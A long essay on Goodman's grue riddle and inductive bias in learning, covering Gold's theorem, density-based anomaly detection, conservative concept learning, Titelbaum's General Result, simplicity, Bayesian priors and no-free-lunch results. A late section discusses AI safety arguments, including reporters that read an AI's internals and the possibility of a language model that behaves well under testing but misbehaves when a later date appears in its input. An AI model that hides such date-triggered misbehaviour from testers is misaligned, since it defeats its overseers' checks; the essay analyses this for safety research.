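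A bias can be a restriction or a ranking. A learner with a restriction leaves some sets out of its hypothesis class, as the English speaker leaves out grue. A learner with a ranking admits those sets but prefers some hypotheses to others. A preference for small hypotheses, for instance, is a large part of how psychologists explain human learning from a few examples. One might hope that a learner with a good enough ranking would need no restrictions, and could admit every set and use further examples to correct its mistakes.

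### Can further examples correct the learner?

E. Mark Gold studied this question in 1967 for languages, which he treated as sets of sentences. His learner receives an endless sequence of examples that includes every member of the target set at least once and nothing outside it. After each example, the learner guesses which set is the target. It succeeds on a set if, whatever the order of the examples, its guess eventually becomes correct and then never changes. It does not have to detect when this has happened.

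Gold proved that no learner succeeds on every member of a class that contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) gives a plain version of the proof. For the class containing the set of all positive whole numbers and each of its finite subsets, the proof works as follows.

1. The teacher shows the number 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}. If the learner never does, it has failed on {1}.
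2. The teacher then shows 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}. Every example so far belongs to that set. If the learner never guesses it, it has failed on {1, 2}.
3. The teacher goes on in the same way with 3, 4 and so on.
4. If the learner makes the expected guess at every stage, it changes its mind forever. But the teacher has now shown every positive whole number, so the learner has failed on the infinite set.

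If the possible concepts are all finite sets, a learner can succeed by always guessing the list of examples seen so far, which will be right once every member of the set has appeared. Adding a single infinite set makes success impossible, because the learner must then at some point stop guessing the list and guess the general concept instead. If the list was right, no positive example can reveal the mistake, since every example the learner sees also belongs to the larger set. The burrito maker faces the same choice between a list of twenty burritos and a concept that covers more.

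Cognitive scientists have often misread Gold's theorem, and Johnson corrects two of their mistakes. First, the proof applies to any learner, whatever its preferences or memory. Some had written that Gold's learner was unbiased, or that it had to test every possible grammar, and inferred that children with sensible biases escape the result. Second, any language on its own is learnable, by a learner that guesses it every time, though others had written as if a particular language could be too complex to learn. The learner fails because of how the sets in the class are related to one another. Gold's result therefore adds to Mitchell's. A learner needs a bias to generalise, but for some classes no ranking is enough, and the learner must leave some sets out altogether.

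In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are learnable in Gold's sense, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) recount in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Every set S in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite part of S such that no other set in the class both contains that part and lies wholly inside S. Once the examples include the whole tell-tale, the learner can guess S without any risk that the right answer is a smaller set inside S. If the learner has to be a computer program, there must also be a procedure that lists a tell-tale for each set. In Gold's class the infinite set has no tell-tale, because any finite part of it is itself a smaller set in the class.

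Now let the class contain two sets, all green emeralds and the green emeralds examined before *t*. This class meets Angluin's condition, but any tell-tale for "green" must include an emerald that nobody examined before *t*. A careful learner will start with the narrower set and switch to the wider one when such an emerald appears. The learner can therefore succeed in the limit, but too late for the gemologist, who wanted to know what to expect before the first such emerald appeared.

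Making one more burrito requires much less than knowing which things are burritos. Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a learner that only has to produce new members of the target set. They proved that for any list of infinite candidate sets numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm eventually produces only new members of the target, even where Gold's theorem rules out identifying the target.

In easy cases, the learner needs only the closure. If the target is a sequence of evenly spaced numbers without an upper limit, and the learner has seen 5 and 8, then 11 and 14 are safe whatever the true spacing is. But if the candidates also include every such sequence with any finite set of stray numbers added, 5 and 8 might both be strays, and the closure contains only the examples. The algorithm then has to go beyond the closure by relying on candidates from the list. It will eventually be right,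 but there is no sign of when, and everything it produces before then may be wrong. Such errors are more tolerable in a program that produces sentences than in one that makes burritos for people to eat.

### Can a probability density replace the predicates?

Modern learning systems often estimate how common different inputs are and treat rare ones as doubtful. They seldom work with lists of predicates. For a continuous quantity, they usually use a probability density, which gives the probability per unit of length at each point. The learner would accept cases where the density of the examples is high and reject cases where it is low, apparently without specifying any respect in which cases must resemble the examples.

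Suppose that a plumber's stock contains pipes with a radius *x* between 0 and 1 centimetre, and that the density of *x* is 2*x*. At *x* = 0.9 the density is 1.8 and at *x* = 0.1 it is 0.2, so the wide pipe looks more typical than the narrow one. But the plumber might instead have recorded the area of the opening, which is proportional to *x*², or the flow of water at a given pressure, which for smooth flow is proportional to *x*⁴. To find the density on a new scale, divide the old density by the rate at which the new quantity changes with *x*. For *z* = *x*⁴ that rate is 4*x*³, and the density is

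2*x* / 4*x*³ = 1 / (2*x*²)

| What the plumber records | Density at the narrow pipe (*x* = 0.1) | Density at the wide pipe (*x* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Radius, *x* | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Area, as *x*² | 1 | 1 |
| Flow, as *x*⁴ | 50 | about 0.62 |

Recording the flow reverses the order of typicality, and recording the area makes all pipes equally typical. Changing the scale doesn't change how common any pipe is, and two per cent of the stock still has a radius between 0.05 and 0.15. Those pipes occupy a tenth of the range on the radius scale but only about a two-thousandth on the flow scale, so their density is much higher on the flow scale.

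The densest region that holds 95 per cent of the stock is also the shortest region that does, so a learner that uses density is again choosing a narrow region. It rejects pipes thinner than about 0.22 centimetres if it measures them by radius, but pipes wider than about 0.97 centimetres if it measures them by flow. Which region is narrowest therefore depends on the scale, just as which predicate was narrowest in the case of the stones depended on which predicates were admitted.

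Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that the problem is general. Anomaly detection means flagging inputs unlike a system's training data. Researchers had found that density models trained on one collection of photographs often failed to flag pictures of house numbers, and many blamed errors in estimating the density. Le Lan and Dinh proposed that, with unlimited data, the verdict on an input should stay the same when someone re-describes all the inputs with a continuous, reversible formula, since the new description contains the same information. Methods based on density violate this principle even when the density is exactly right.

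They showed that re-description can make the methods fail badly. Under mild conditions, for almost any continuous score for the inputs, including one that is high for all the anomalies, there is a re-description on which the density at every point equals that score. Fixing the overall shape of the data in advance, for instance by requiring it to form a standard bell curve, does not solve the problem if the data have two or more dimensions, because a re-description can still exchange the densities of any two points and leave the shape as it was.

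Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody measures pixels in units designed to deceive a detector. But they point out that camera tuning, the colour response of film and processing steps such as reducing an image's resolution already transform inputs, and that nobody fully understands how this affects anomaly detection. In one of their examples, which uses ordinary colour values, a picture is almost entirely shades of black with a few white pixels. Most people would call the white pixels the anomalies, but the blacks are spread over a much larger range of colour values than the whites, so the two have the same density. A perfect density model would instead flag the pixels of a particular dark grey that is hard to tell from black, because only those have a lower density.

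Engineers can remove the dependence on scale by dividing the density of the examples by a background density, which represents how anomalies are likely to be distributed. A change of scale alters both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But someone has to choose the background. If anomalous pipes are spread evenly over radius, the wide pipe has the higher ratio, 1.8 against 0.2, and if they are spread evenly over flow, the narrow one does, 50 against 0.62. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes a proof that density alone is the best possible score if anomalies are uniformly distributed. This justifies using density alone if we know on which scale they are uniform. The plumber may well have a reason to care about flow, but it will come from what the pipes are for and not from the stock.

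### Taylor's burritos and Armstrong's

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, applied a comparison of two distributions to the burrito problem in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. She imagines a system with a factory that can arrange atoms one by one, and files that record the exact arrangement of atoms in each training burrito. From the files, the system learns a distribution *b* over possible burritos, using an idealised prediction method that no real computer could run. If the factory could print any arrangement, the system could draw a burrito from *b* and print it. But the factory may be able to print only some arrangements, which form the feasible set *F*. The system could instead draw from *b* restricted to *F*, but this is dangerous if *F* happens to contain only terrible burritos, such as ones full of hostile microscopic machines, because the system would then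 be sure to print one.

Taylor's safeguard is a measure of how far the restriction departs from nature, in "bits of unnaturalness":

*u* = −log₂ (probability that a burrito drawn from *b* is in *F*)

*u* is 3 if one natural burrito in eight is feasible, and about 20 if one in a million is. More generally, the system may draw from any distribution *q*, and *u* is then the largest value of log₂(*q*/*b*) over all burritos. No burrito is more than 2^*u* times as likely under *q* as under *b*, so the expected harm from a burrito drawn from *q* is at most 2^*u* times that from a natural one, as long as harm is never negative. If one natural burrito in a trillion is deadly, a system limited to 20 bits makes a deadly one at most about once in a million.

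This bound has an advantage over the narrowest concept because it lets the system make new burritos while limiting the added risk. But harmless novelty also counts as unnatural. Taylor warned that the system "could very well end up paralyzed", since any new cooking method produces burritos that earlier methods were very unlikely to produce. To permit harmless changes, someone would have to specify which departures from the natural distribution are safe, and she saw no clear way to do so. The bits also add up across burritos. Ten independent burritos at 3 bits each total 30 bits, so the whole batch can be about a billion times likelier than it would be in nature.

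All of this depends on *b*. A commenter on the proposal noted that an arrangement of atoms can be closer to one training burrito than any other training burrito is, and that most such arrangements would be toxic. A better representation of burritos would make the acceptable ones easier to find, which the commenter called the problem of identifying the right *b*. A commenter on Arbital's page about conservative concepts likewise pointed out that the approach depends on a good distribution over what it means to be a burrito.

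Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, constructed a case in which *b* goes wrong. A distant burst of gamma rays raises the level of radioactive carbon in the world's food, and all the training burritos come from that period, so the system learns the raised level as a feature of burritos. By the time it starts work, the radiation has faded, and no burrito it can make from ordinary ingredients fits *b*. Armstrong calls the unnaturalness infinite. Giving the system more options may not solve the problem. If some training burritos had bits of tin foil in them, *b* would allow the amount of metal to vary, and a system with more options could fill a burrito with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon and so restore the radioactive proportion. By Taylor's measure, adding these burritos to the feasible set would make the set more natural.

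Taylor replied that burritos full of machines should be very unnatural, since natural burritos contain none. Armstrong agreed, but said that *b* made machine-filled burritos only improbable, whereas it ruled out burritos with ordinary radioactivity altogether. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example.

The prediction method Taylor had in mind never gives any arrangement a probability of zero, so ordinary burritos would be very improbable but not impossible. The dispute then depends on whether *b* gives a higher probability to ordinary burritos or to burritos with machines. Suppose ordinary burritos have a total probability of 2^−60 and burritos with machines 2^−40. Adding the machines to the feasible set lowers *u* from 60 to about 40, and a system that draws from *b* restricted to that set is about a million times more likely to choose a burrito with machines than an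 ordinary one. If burritos with machines have a probability of 2^−80 instead, *u* hardly changes and the ordinary burrito is about a million times more likely. Armstrong's worry is correct for the first set of numbers and Taylor's reply for the second. The training burritos varied in metal but not in radioactivity, which gives Armstrong's numbers some support. How much support depends on whether *b* treats a microscopic machine as a little more metal or as something that no burrito has ever contained.

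## Can evidence alone choose between green and grue?

Every learner discussed so far has brought something of its own to the examples, such as a list of predicates, a scale of measurement or a distribution over burritos. Perhaps a learner could get this from evidence too. A gemologist, for example, has studied chemistry and knows how other minerals behave, and this knowledge might support "green" over "grue" even if the colours of a thousand emeralds alone do not.

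Titelbaum (2010) argues in *Not Enough There There* that no body of evidence, however large, is enough by itself to decide between green and grue. Goodman had tried his invented predicates on only a few theories of confirmation, all by his contemporaries, but Titelbaum proved a theorem, which he calls the General Result, about any procedure that judges hypotheses by evidence. The procedure may be a formal theory, a set of rough habits or an expert's trained judgement.

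### The General Result

Suppose that evidence *e* can favour one hypothesis, *h*₁, over another, *h*₂. Titelbaum is interested in objective favouring, which depends only on these three propositions and not on who is judging. The theorem concerns three conditions:

1. Favouring has a direction. If *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂, it does not also favour *h*₂ over *h*₁.
2. Favouring is substantive. It holds in at least one case where the three propositions are logically independent, meaning that any of them could be true while the others are false, in every combination. A relation that failed this condition would be little use for prediction, since what we have observed rarely proves or refutes a claim about tomorrow.
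3. Favouring treats swapped predicates alike. Suppose *e* favours *h*₁ over *h*₂, and someone exchanges two basic predicates throughout all three sentences. Then the new *e* favours the new *h*₁ over the new *h*₂.

No relation can meet all three conditions. The third applies in any language that can state everything relevant and whose basic sentences are logically independent. In effect, it rules out favoring any predicate before the evidence comes in.

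Two stones are enough to show the conflict. Let G mean "green" and R mean "grue", and take both as basic. If every stone is green or blue, G and R sort stones as follows:

| Stone | G? | R? |
|---|---|---|
| Green, examined before *t* | yes | yes |
| Green, not examined before *t* | yes | no |
| Blue, not examined before *t* | no | yes |
| Blue, examined before *t* | no | no |

The gemologist has examined stone *a* and found it green, and nobody will examine stone *b* until after *t*. In the new language, *a* is both G and R, while *b* is exactly one of the two, and she wants to know which.

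Now swap the predicates. The evidence becomes "*a* is both R and G, and *b* is exactly one of the two", which is the same statement as before. But "*b* is G" has become "*b* is R", and "*b* is R" has become "*b* is G". If the evidence favoured the green prediction, the third condition would make it favour the grue prediction too, and the first condition forbids that. So it favours neither. (The evidence here rules out both predictions being true together, so the three propositions are not fully independent. Leaving out what she knows about *b* makes them independent and gives the same tie.)

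An English speaker would not notice this tie. If her basic predicates are "green" and "examined before *t*", swapping them changes the evidence, because "*b* is not examined before *t*" becomes "*b* is not green". But the two languages can express the same facts about the stones, and whether one fact favours another cannot depend on the language used to state them.

### How the proof works

G and R suit this example because the evidence bears equally on both. Titelbaum's proof shows how to construct such predicates for any logically independent evidence and hypotheses. A simplified version of one of his examples illustrates the method. Someone draws a number from 1 to 10, and the evidence is that it is between 1 and 5. This evidence seems to favour "the number is odd" over "the number is between 4 and 7", because three of the five remaining numbers are odd and only two are between 4 and 7.

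1. Sort the numbers by which statements they make true. Within the evidence, 1 and 3 fit only "odd", and 4 fits only "4 to 7". Outside it, 9 fits only "odd" and 6 fits only "4 to 7". The rest fit both hypotheses or neither, so exchanging the hypotheses does not affect them.
2. Give every number that fits only "odd" a partner that fits only "4 to 7", with both inside the evidence or both outside it. The 9 can pair with the 6. But the 1 and the 3 have only the 4 between them.
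3. Split the 4 into two cases by adding an unrelated fact, such as whether a certain coin landed heads. The 1 can then pair with "4 and heads" and the 3 with "4 and tails". Titelbaum assumes that another independent property is always available for this purpose. One of his suggestions is whether an object's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place.
4. Introduce two new predicates, P and Q. In each pair, the "odd" member is P and not Q, and its partner is Q and not P. The cases that fit both hypotheses or only the evidence are both P and Q. Further predicates distinguish one pair from another.

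Swapping P and Q now exchanges "odd" with "4 to 7" and leaves "1 to 5" unchanged. The evidence leaves six cases in the new language, because the 4 counts twice. Three of them are odd and three are from 4 to 7, so the preference for "odd" disappears.

If the draw was fair, the 4 should not count twice. Each half of the 4 is then half as probable as the 1, and "odd" is more probable after all. This is a good reason, but it adds to the evidence the claim that the draw was fair. The theorem then applies to the enlarged evidence, and something still has to connect the word "fair" with equal expectations for the ten numbers rather than for the cases that P and Q pick out.

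The theorem allows a relation to favour green, as long as it treats green as special from the start. Titelbaum pictures all the ways the world could be as points in a rectangle. Evidence is represented by a circle, which rules out the points outside it but does not rank the points inside. If some of the points inside then look more probable than others, that is because of how they were arranged before the circle was drawn.

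### Titelbaum's circle

Some properties may really be special, as David Lewis believed (he called them "natural"), but a learner would still have to find out which ones. Titelbaum imagines an agent, Pedro, who tries to do this from everything he has observed. No observation entails that green is special and grue is not, so Pedro has to work out which list of special properties his evidence favours, and he can't do that without already having such a list.

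Subtler methods, such as looking for the best explanation of all his evidence or settling the list and the conclusions at the same time, would not help Pedro. The General Result covers any method that takes two hypotheses and some evidence and returns a judgement. If such a method ever reaches a substantive judgement, it must have treated some properties differently from others before he gave it any evidence.

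Goodman's idea of adjusting rules and accepted inferences until they agree suggests another method. Titelbaum proved a corollary about such adjustment when the evidence is fixed. Suppose Pedro starts from a list that includes green, and his twin starts from the same list and opinions with grue in place of green throughout. If they end with different judgements, the result depends on where they started. If both reach the same correct judgement, the adjustment process must itself have treated green and grue differently, because the two cases are otherwise symmetric. The corollary does not apply to someone who keeps collecting evidence, and Titelbaum allows that new observations may gradually correct a bad start.

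He sees three ways to avoid the circle, each of which gives up one of the assumptions behind it.

The rationalist says that people can know which properties are special without any evidence. Titelbaum cannot disprove this, but he thinks it requires an implausibly powerful kind of reasoning. Banning predicates with complicated definitions would not solve the problem. When Titelbaum was a graduate student, "at home" applied to three different addresses in turn, yet anyone could safely have predicted that he would be at home at the end of the day. What seems obvious has also changed over time. Aristotelian physicists thought that lifeless things naturally moved in straight lines below the moon and in circles beyond it. They saw this as a difference in kind, and later physicists had to discover that location made no difference.

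Hard externalism, as Titelbaum calls it, accepts that evidence objectively favours some hypotheses but denies that anyone can tell when it does. On this view, a gemologist who projects green reasons well but cannot know it. Titelbaum objects that Copernicus's followers could tell that their evidence favoured a sun-centred system, even though they were wrong about many of the basic properties in astronomy. He admits that this will not convince a committed externalist.

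He prefers the third way, which he calls subjectivism. It treats favouring as a relation between four things, the fourth being some feature of the person who judges, such as their language, biology or initial degrees of belief. This avoids the circle, because Pedro can find out what language he speaks without first finding out which properties are special. But it also means that two people with the same evidence may rationally reach different conclusions. It is hard to see how a subjectivist could then fault people who grew up with "grue" for expecting a blue emerald. The theorem doesn't force anyone to accept this consequence, since it requires only that the preference for green come from somewhere other than the evidence.

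### Simplicity and the theory with one symbol

Preferring simple theories seems like a neutral way to choose between green and grue, because the preference can be stated without mentioning either of them or any other property. Albert Einstein said that science aims to cover the most facts with the fewest hypotheses. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that this aim requires a way to count hypotheses, and that a trick reduces the count to one for any theory.

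Take a theory with two laws, *y* = 2*x* and *z* = *x* + 1, and define a new quantity:

Ξ = (*y* − 2*x*)² + (*z* − *x* − 1)²

Neither square can be negative, so Ξ is zero exactly when both laws hold. The short equation "Ξ = 0" therefore expresses the whole theory. The same method works for a theory with a thousand laws, or for an absurd one that happens to fit the data. If Ξ is the number of emeralds that are not grue, "Ξ = 0" means that all emeralds are grue.

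Scorzato shows that other versions of simplicity fail in the same way. Some philosophers prefer theories with fewer kinds of entity, but anyone can define one kind that includes all the others. Others count ad hoc assumptions, which are added only to make a theory fit data that would otherwise count against it. But if the theory has a single hypothesis, we can't separate its ad hoc part from the rest.

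The obvious reply is to count the length of Ξ's definition too. That stops the trick, but the length depends on the language in which the definition is written, and "grue" takes fewer words to express than "green" for people who start with "grue" and "bleen". A grue speaker can translate any English theory by adding a short dictionary to it, so the shortest versions of a theory in the two languages differ by no more than the length of a dictionary. This difference hardly matters for a very long theory. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" differ in length by only about one dictionary entry in either language, so the choice of language can change which is shorter.

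Scorzato thinks simplicity can still decide between green and grue if a theory's basic quantities must be ones people can measure directly. The choice then depends on measurement as well as simplicity.

### Sober on priors and likelihoods

Bayesian reasoning, which measures the support for a hypothesis by its probability, makes it possible to say exactly where a preference for green enters. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis *H* given evidence *E* is

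P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

P(*H*) is the prior, the probability of *H* before the evidence, and P(*E* | *H*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if *H* is true. P(*E*) is the same for all hypotheses, so one hypothesis can end up more probable than another only if it had a higher prior or a higher likelihood.

Sober's *No Model, No Inference* applies this to both generalisations. If a gemologist examines a thousand emeralds before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that she will find them green. Both likelihoods are 1, so any difference in the final probabilities must come from the priors. Suppose the priors are 0.2 for green and 0.002 for grue, and the probability of the evidence is 0.25. The evidence raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.008, so green remains a hundred times more probable than grue. Green's probability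 rises more only because it started higher.

Sober does not believe that prior probabilities settle the choice between green and grue. He argues that an objective prior would have to describe some chance process, and no such process produced the laws of nature. A prior that only reflects one person's beliefs gives no one else a reason to agree.

Predictions raise a further difficulty, because a generalisation can become more probable without its next instance doing so. Suppose someone fills an urn with a thousand balls, tossing a coin each time to decide between a green ball and a red one. An observer draws 250 balls without putting them back, and all are green. The probability that every ball in the urn was green has risen from 1/2^1000 to 1/2^750, an enormous increase. Yet the next ball is still as likely to be red as green, because its colour depended on a separate toss. (Sober's own version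 has the observer put each ball back. That spoils the example, since she may then draw the same ball twice, and the probability of green on the next draw rises to about 0.6.)

So the past colours of emeralds support a prediction only if they are connected with future colours. Sober measures the connection by a covariance, *c*. Let *p* be the probability of the evidence, that all the emeralds examined so far are green, and let *q* be the prior probability that the next one will be green. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is *pq*. If it is *pq* + *c* instead, then

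P(next is green | *E*) = (*pq* + *c*) / *p* = *q* + *c*/*p*

The evidence raises the probability that the next emerald is green only if *c* is positive. It raises that probability above 0.5 only if *c* is greater than *p*(1 − 2*q*)/2. With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.08. If *c* is 0.05, a run of green emeralds raises the probability that the next one is green from 0.3 to 0.425, so it is still more likely to be some other colour than green.

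A positive *c* also means that the evidence is more probable if the next emerald is green than if it is not. So with predictions, a preference for green may come from the likelihoods as well as the priors. Either way, this preference depends on what the gemologist assumes about the world. She might believe that emeralds share a microstructure that determines their colour, which would give her a reason to expect their colours to match before she had seen any.

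Pedro would ask how she knows about the microstructure. Every emerald tested so far was examined before *t*, so the results also fit a grue-like claim that emeralds not examined by then have a different microstructure. This would not trouble Sober, who thinks it is a mistake to look for a reason that depends only on past experience and pure logic. He compares the question to asking what kind of butter can cut a diamond. His view seems right as an account of scientific practice, where people always start with some beliefs about how their samples came about. It is less useful to someone designing a learner, who has to decide which beliefs to give it.

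### Counting changes of mind

Another proposal judges learning methods by how well they reach the truth, without first deciding which hypotheses are more probable. In 1999 the philosopher Oliver Schulte argued that a learner should choose a method that is certain to settle on the truth eventually, with no more changes of mind than necessary. By this standard, he claimed, the learner should project green.

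Suppose that emeralds arrive one at a time and the learner considers two kinds of hypothesis: that all are green, or that they are green up to some point and blue from then on. The change could come at any emerald. A learner that starts by guessing "all green" keeps that guess until a blue emerald arrives. It then knows where the change came and switches to the correct hypothesis, so it changes its guess at most once.

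Suppose another learner sees a thousand green emeralds and guesses that the change will come at emerald 1,001. If that emerald is green, the learner has to give up its guess. If green emeralds keep coming, it must eventually guess "all green", or it would never reach the truth in a world where all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may still turn up later and force another change. In the worst case this learner retracts two guesses, and would have done better to project green.

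This argument depends on which hypotheses are on the list, not on which words are basic, since renaming the colours doesn't change the number of retractions. "All green" is special on that list because, however many green emeralds have arrived, some hypothesis with a later change still fits them all. If the list contained only "all green" and "green up to emerald 1,000, then blue", either guess would risk one retraction and the rule wouldn't favour either.

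David Chart replied in 2000 that the method does not solve Goodman's riddle, because it favours a grue-like prediction when given some other sets of hypotheses. An emerald is grue if it is green and among the first thousand, or blue and later, and bleen if the colours are swapped. One such set contains "all grue" and every hypothesis on which emeralds are grue up to some point and bleen from then on. This set includes "all green", which is the hypothesis that the change from grue to bleen comes at emerald 1,001.

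| After a thousand green emeralds, the learner projects | Most retractions, green-to-blue list | Most retractions, grue-to-bleen list |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 2 |
| Grue | 2 | 1 |

On the new list of hypotheses, a learner who projects green may find that emerald 1,001 is blue, switch to "all grue", and later have to switch again when green emeralds return. A learner who projects grue changes its mind at most once. Schulte responded by separating the question of what to believe from the question of which hypotheses to take seriously. His rule is a real advance on the first question, but it applies only after someone has chosen the list, and Goodman's riddle also concerns that choice.

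### No free lunch

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible target concepts, every learner makes the same proportion of errors on cases it has not seen. This result, one of the "no free lunch" theorems, extends Mitchell's point about unbiased learners because it implies that no bias is better than another on this average.

Suppose three stones remain unexamined and each may be green or blue, so there are eight possibilities. A learner who guesses that all three are green gets all three right in one possibility, two right in three possibilities, one right in another three, and none right in the last. That makes 12 correct guesses out of 24. A learner who always guesses blue also gets 12 right, and one who guesses at random averages 12.

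The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that all learners are equally good. An average that gives the eight possibilities equal weight treats each stone's colour as independent of the others, as in the urn filled by coin tosses, where *c* is zero and nobody could learn anything about the next ball. Equal weights therefore amount to a strong belief that the past is no guide to the future, though they can look like a neutral way to represent ignorance.

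Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald answered the sceptical reading of the no-free-lunch theorems in 2021, arguing that it treats learning algorithms as if they took only data as input. Many standard algorithms also take a model, a hypothesis class that the user supplies for each task. The algorithm can be general, but its guarantee is relative to the model.

A standard guarantee of this kind applies to a model with 1,000 concepts, one of which is right. The learner receives 231 randomly chosen cases, each correctly labelled as belonging to the right concept or not. The probability that a concept that is wrong about more than 5 per cent of cases fits all 231 is less than 0.95^231, or about 7 in a million. Even if nearly a thousand concepts are this inaccurate, the chance that any of them fits all the cases is below 1 per cent. A learner that picks any concept fitting the data will therefore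 very probably be right about at least 95 per cent of new cases from the same source.

This explains how some learning methods can be better than others despite Wolpert's theorem. But like the cautious learner's guarantee, it holds only if the right concept is in the model, and it gives no reason to put "green" there rather than "grue".

### Two arguments about AI

Some writers have used similar reasoning to argue that certain goals of AI safety research are unattainable. Both of the following arguments risk proving too much, because the same steps might also establish something plainly false.

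*Implications of automated ontology identification*, by Alex Flint and his co-authors, discusses an AI system that predicts events using internal concepts unlike ours. People want to know whether a diamond is still safe in its vault. They can label easy cases, and they want an algorithm that uses those labels to build a "reporter", a program that answers the question from the system's internal computations. The reporter must be conservative, answering yes only when the true answer is yes. It must also be helpful, answering yes in at least one case that people could not have labelled. The algorithm only has to work when the system already computes something sufficiently close to the answer.

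The argument against such an algorithm is that it would let people add the reporter's new answers to their labels, build a better reporter from the larger set, and repeat. They would eventually have a perfect oracle that decides even the strangest cases, starting from a finite set of easy ones. Flint and his co-authors suspected that this was impossible but could not prove it.

A reader objected in the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification* that a reporter might answer the easy questions and a few hard ones without anyone being able to repeat the process for ever. A learner that picks the narrowest concept fitting its examples supports this objection. Suppose it considers only "green" and "green and lighter than a kilogram", and has seen some light green stones from before *t*. It accepts all light green stones, including unexamined ones, so it is helpful, and it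 is conservative if either concept is right. But adding its new answers to the examples changes nothing, and it never accepts a heavy stone. The regress starts only if the algorithm must be helpful again with every larger set of labels. Even then, it could keep adding cases for ever without reaching a particular one.

A perfect oracle built from a few labels isn't absurd in itself either. Two points determine every other point on a line, if we already know it is a line. If the argument is meant to show that finite data can never settle infinitely many cases, it would rule out determining a line this way too. It does show that a guarantee of safety must rest partly on assumptions about which concepts are possible. Two different concepts of a safe diamond may agree on every labelled case and disagree about a new one, and a conservative reporter that allows for both can't answer yes in the new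 case.

Another reply was that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" when a case is unclear. If someone takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether it is the same diamond. A planner could avoid such cases by choosing a future in which the diamond is clearly safe. This is a good answer to the demand for an oracle, but the reporter still needs a way to recognise unclear cases. A learner that considers only "grue" and "bleen" confidently accepts a blue emerald after *t*, while one that considers every possible set finds every new case ambiguous.

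In 2024, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argued more broadly that no finite amount of testing can establish which function a large language model has learned. For every well-behaved function that fits the tests, infinitely many others fit them equally well but misbehave under some condition that has not yet arisen. He concluded that a model is always far more likely to be misaligned with human values than aligned.

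The claim about testing is right if it means testing with no other assumptions, but then it applies to everything. Engineers have only tested bridges before *t*, and infinitely many hypotheses fit those tests but predict that the bridges will collapse afterwards. The same is true of aspirin, calculators and people we know well. If this were enough to show that nobody can know what a language model will do, it would also show that nobody can know that a calculator will add correctly tomorrow.

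The conclusion about probability is also faulty because outnumbering the good functions makes a bad one more probable only if all of them get roughly equal weight. That same assumption made learning impossible in Wolpert's average. The bad functions also aren't all equally available to a real model. A network with fixed weights has no internal clock, so it can behave differently after *t* only if something in its input differs, such as a date in the text. That still leaves plenty of room for bad behaviour, because a model often receives the date or can infer it from the news. But testers can vary the date in the input today, whereas the gemologist cannot examine an emerald today that nobody examines until after *t*.

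## What could make some predicates the right ones?

If Titelbaum is right that evidence alone cannot favour green over grue, a learner that expects green emeralds must get its preference from somewhere else. Goodman traced the preference to the history of people's predictions. Other philosophers have looked for its source in the structure of the world, in the geometry of perception and in what instruments can measure. To use any of these, a learner would need a way to find out which predicates they favour.

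### Goodman's entrenchment

Goodman's answer in *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue". The entrenchment of a predicate is how often people have projected it, or another predicate with the same extension. French speakers who made predictions with "vert" therefore added to the entrenchment of "green". A novelist could use "grue" on every page without entrenching it, because only projections count.

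Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses of the form "all A are B" and use four terms:

- A hypothesis is **supported** if at least one examined case fits it.
- It is **violated** if at least one examined case contradicts it.
- It is **exhausted** if no unexamined cases remain.
- It is **overridden** if it conflicts with a hypothesis that has an equally good record and uses a much better entrenched predicate.

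The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the resulting definitions. A hypothesis is projectible if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated, exhausted or overridden. At *t*, a gemologist who has found a thousand green emeralds and no others would get these results:

| Hypothesis | Supported? | Violated? | Exhausted? | Overridden? | Result |
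|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | yes | no | no | no | projectible |
| All emeralds are grue | yes | no | no | yes | unprojectible |
| All emeralds are red | no | yes | no | not needed | unprojectible |
| All emeralds examined before *t* are green | yes | no | yes | not needed | unprojectible |

The first two hypotheses have the same record but give different predictions for emerald 1,001. Only the history of the two words separates them. People who had grown up making predictions with "grue" could follow the same rules and expect a blue stone. Goodman accepted this dependence on history. He thought a way of sorting things is right because it is entrenched, and that we cannot explain its entrenchment by saying it was right all along.

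If every predicate had to earn its own entrenchment, scientists could hardly introduce new ones. Goodman therefore allowed a predicate to inherit entrenchment from a parent, which is a predicate true of the whole class of things that the new one picks out. His example was "army division", which is true of the 26th Division and so is a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division". Suppose a mineralogist discovers a mineral and names it novite. Nobody has projected "novite" before, but "mineral species" is one of its parents, and chemists have projected that for a long time. A rival new word might be true of novite examined before *t* and of quartz not so examined. No mineral species consists of that mixture, so the rival lacks this parent and "novite" is better entrenched from the start. (Goodman also let generalisations about many such classes, which he called overhypotheses, support a generalisation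 about a new one.)

The usual objection is that entrenchment records a habit without justifying it. Goodman had already given up on justifying induction from outside our practice, so he would not have thought this a serious failing. But it is still odd to expect a green stone because of what people have said about other stones, since their predictions have no effect on the colour of emerald 1,001.

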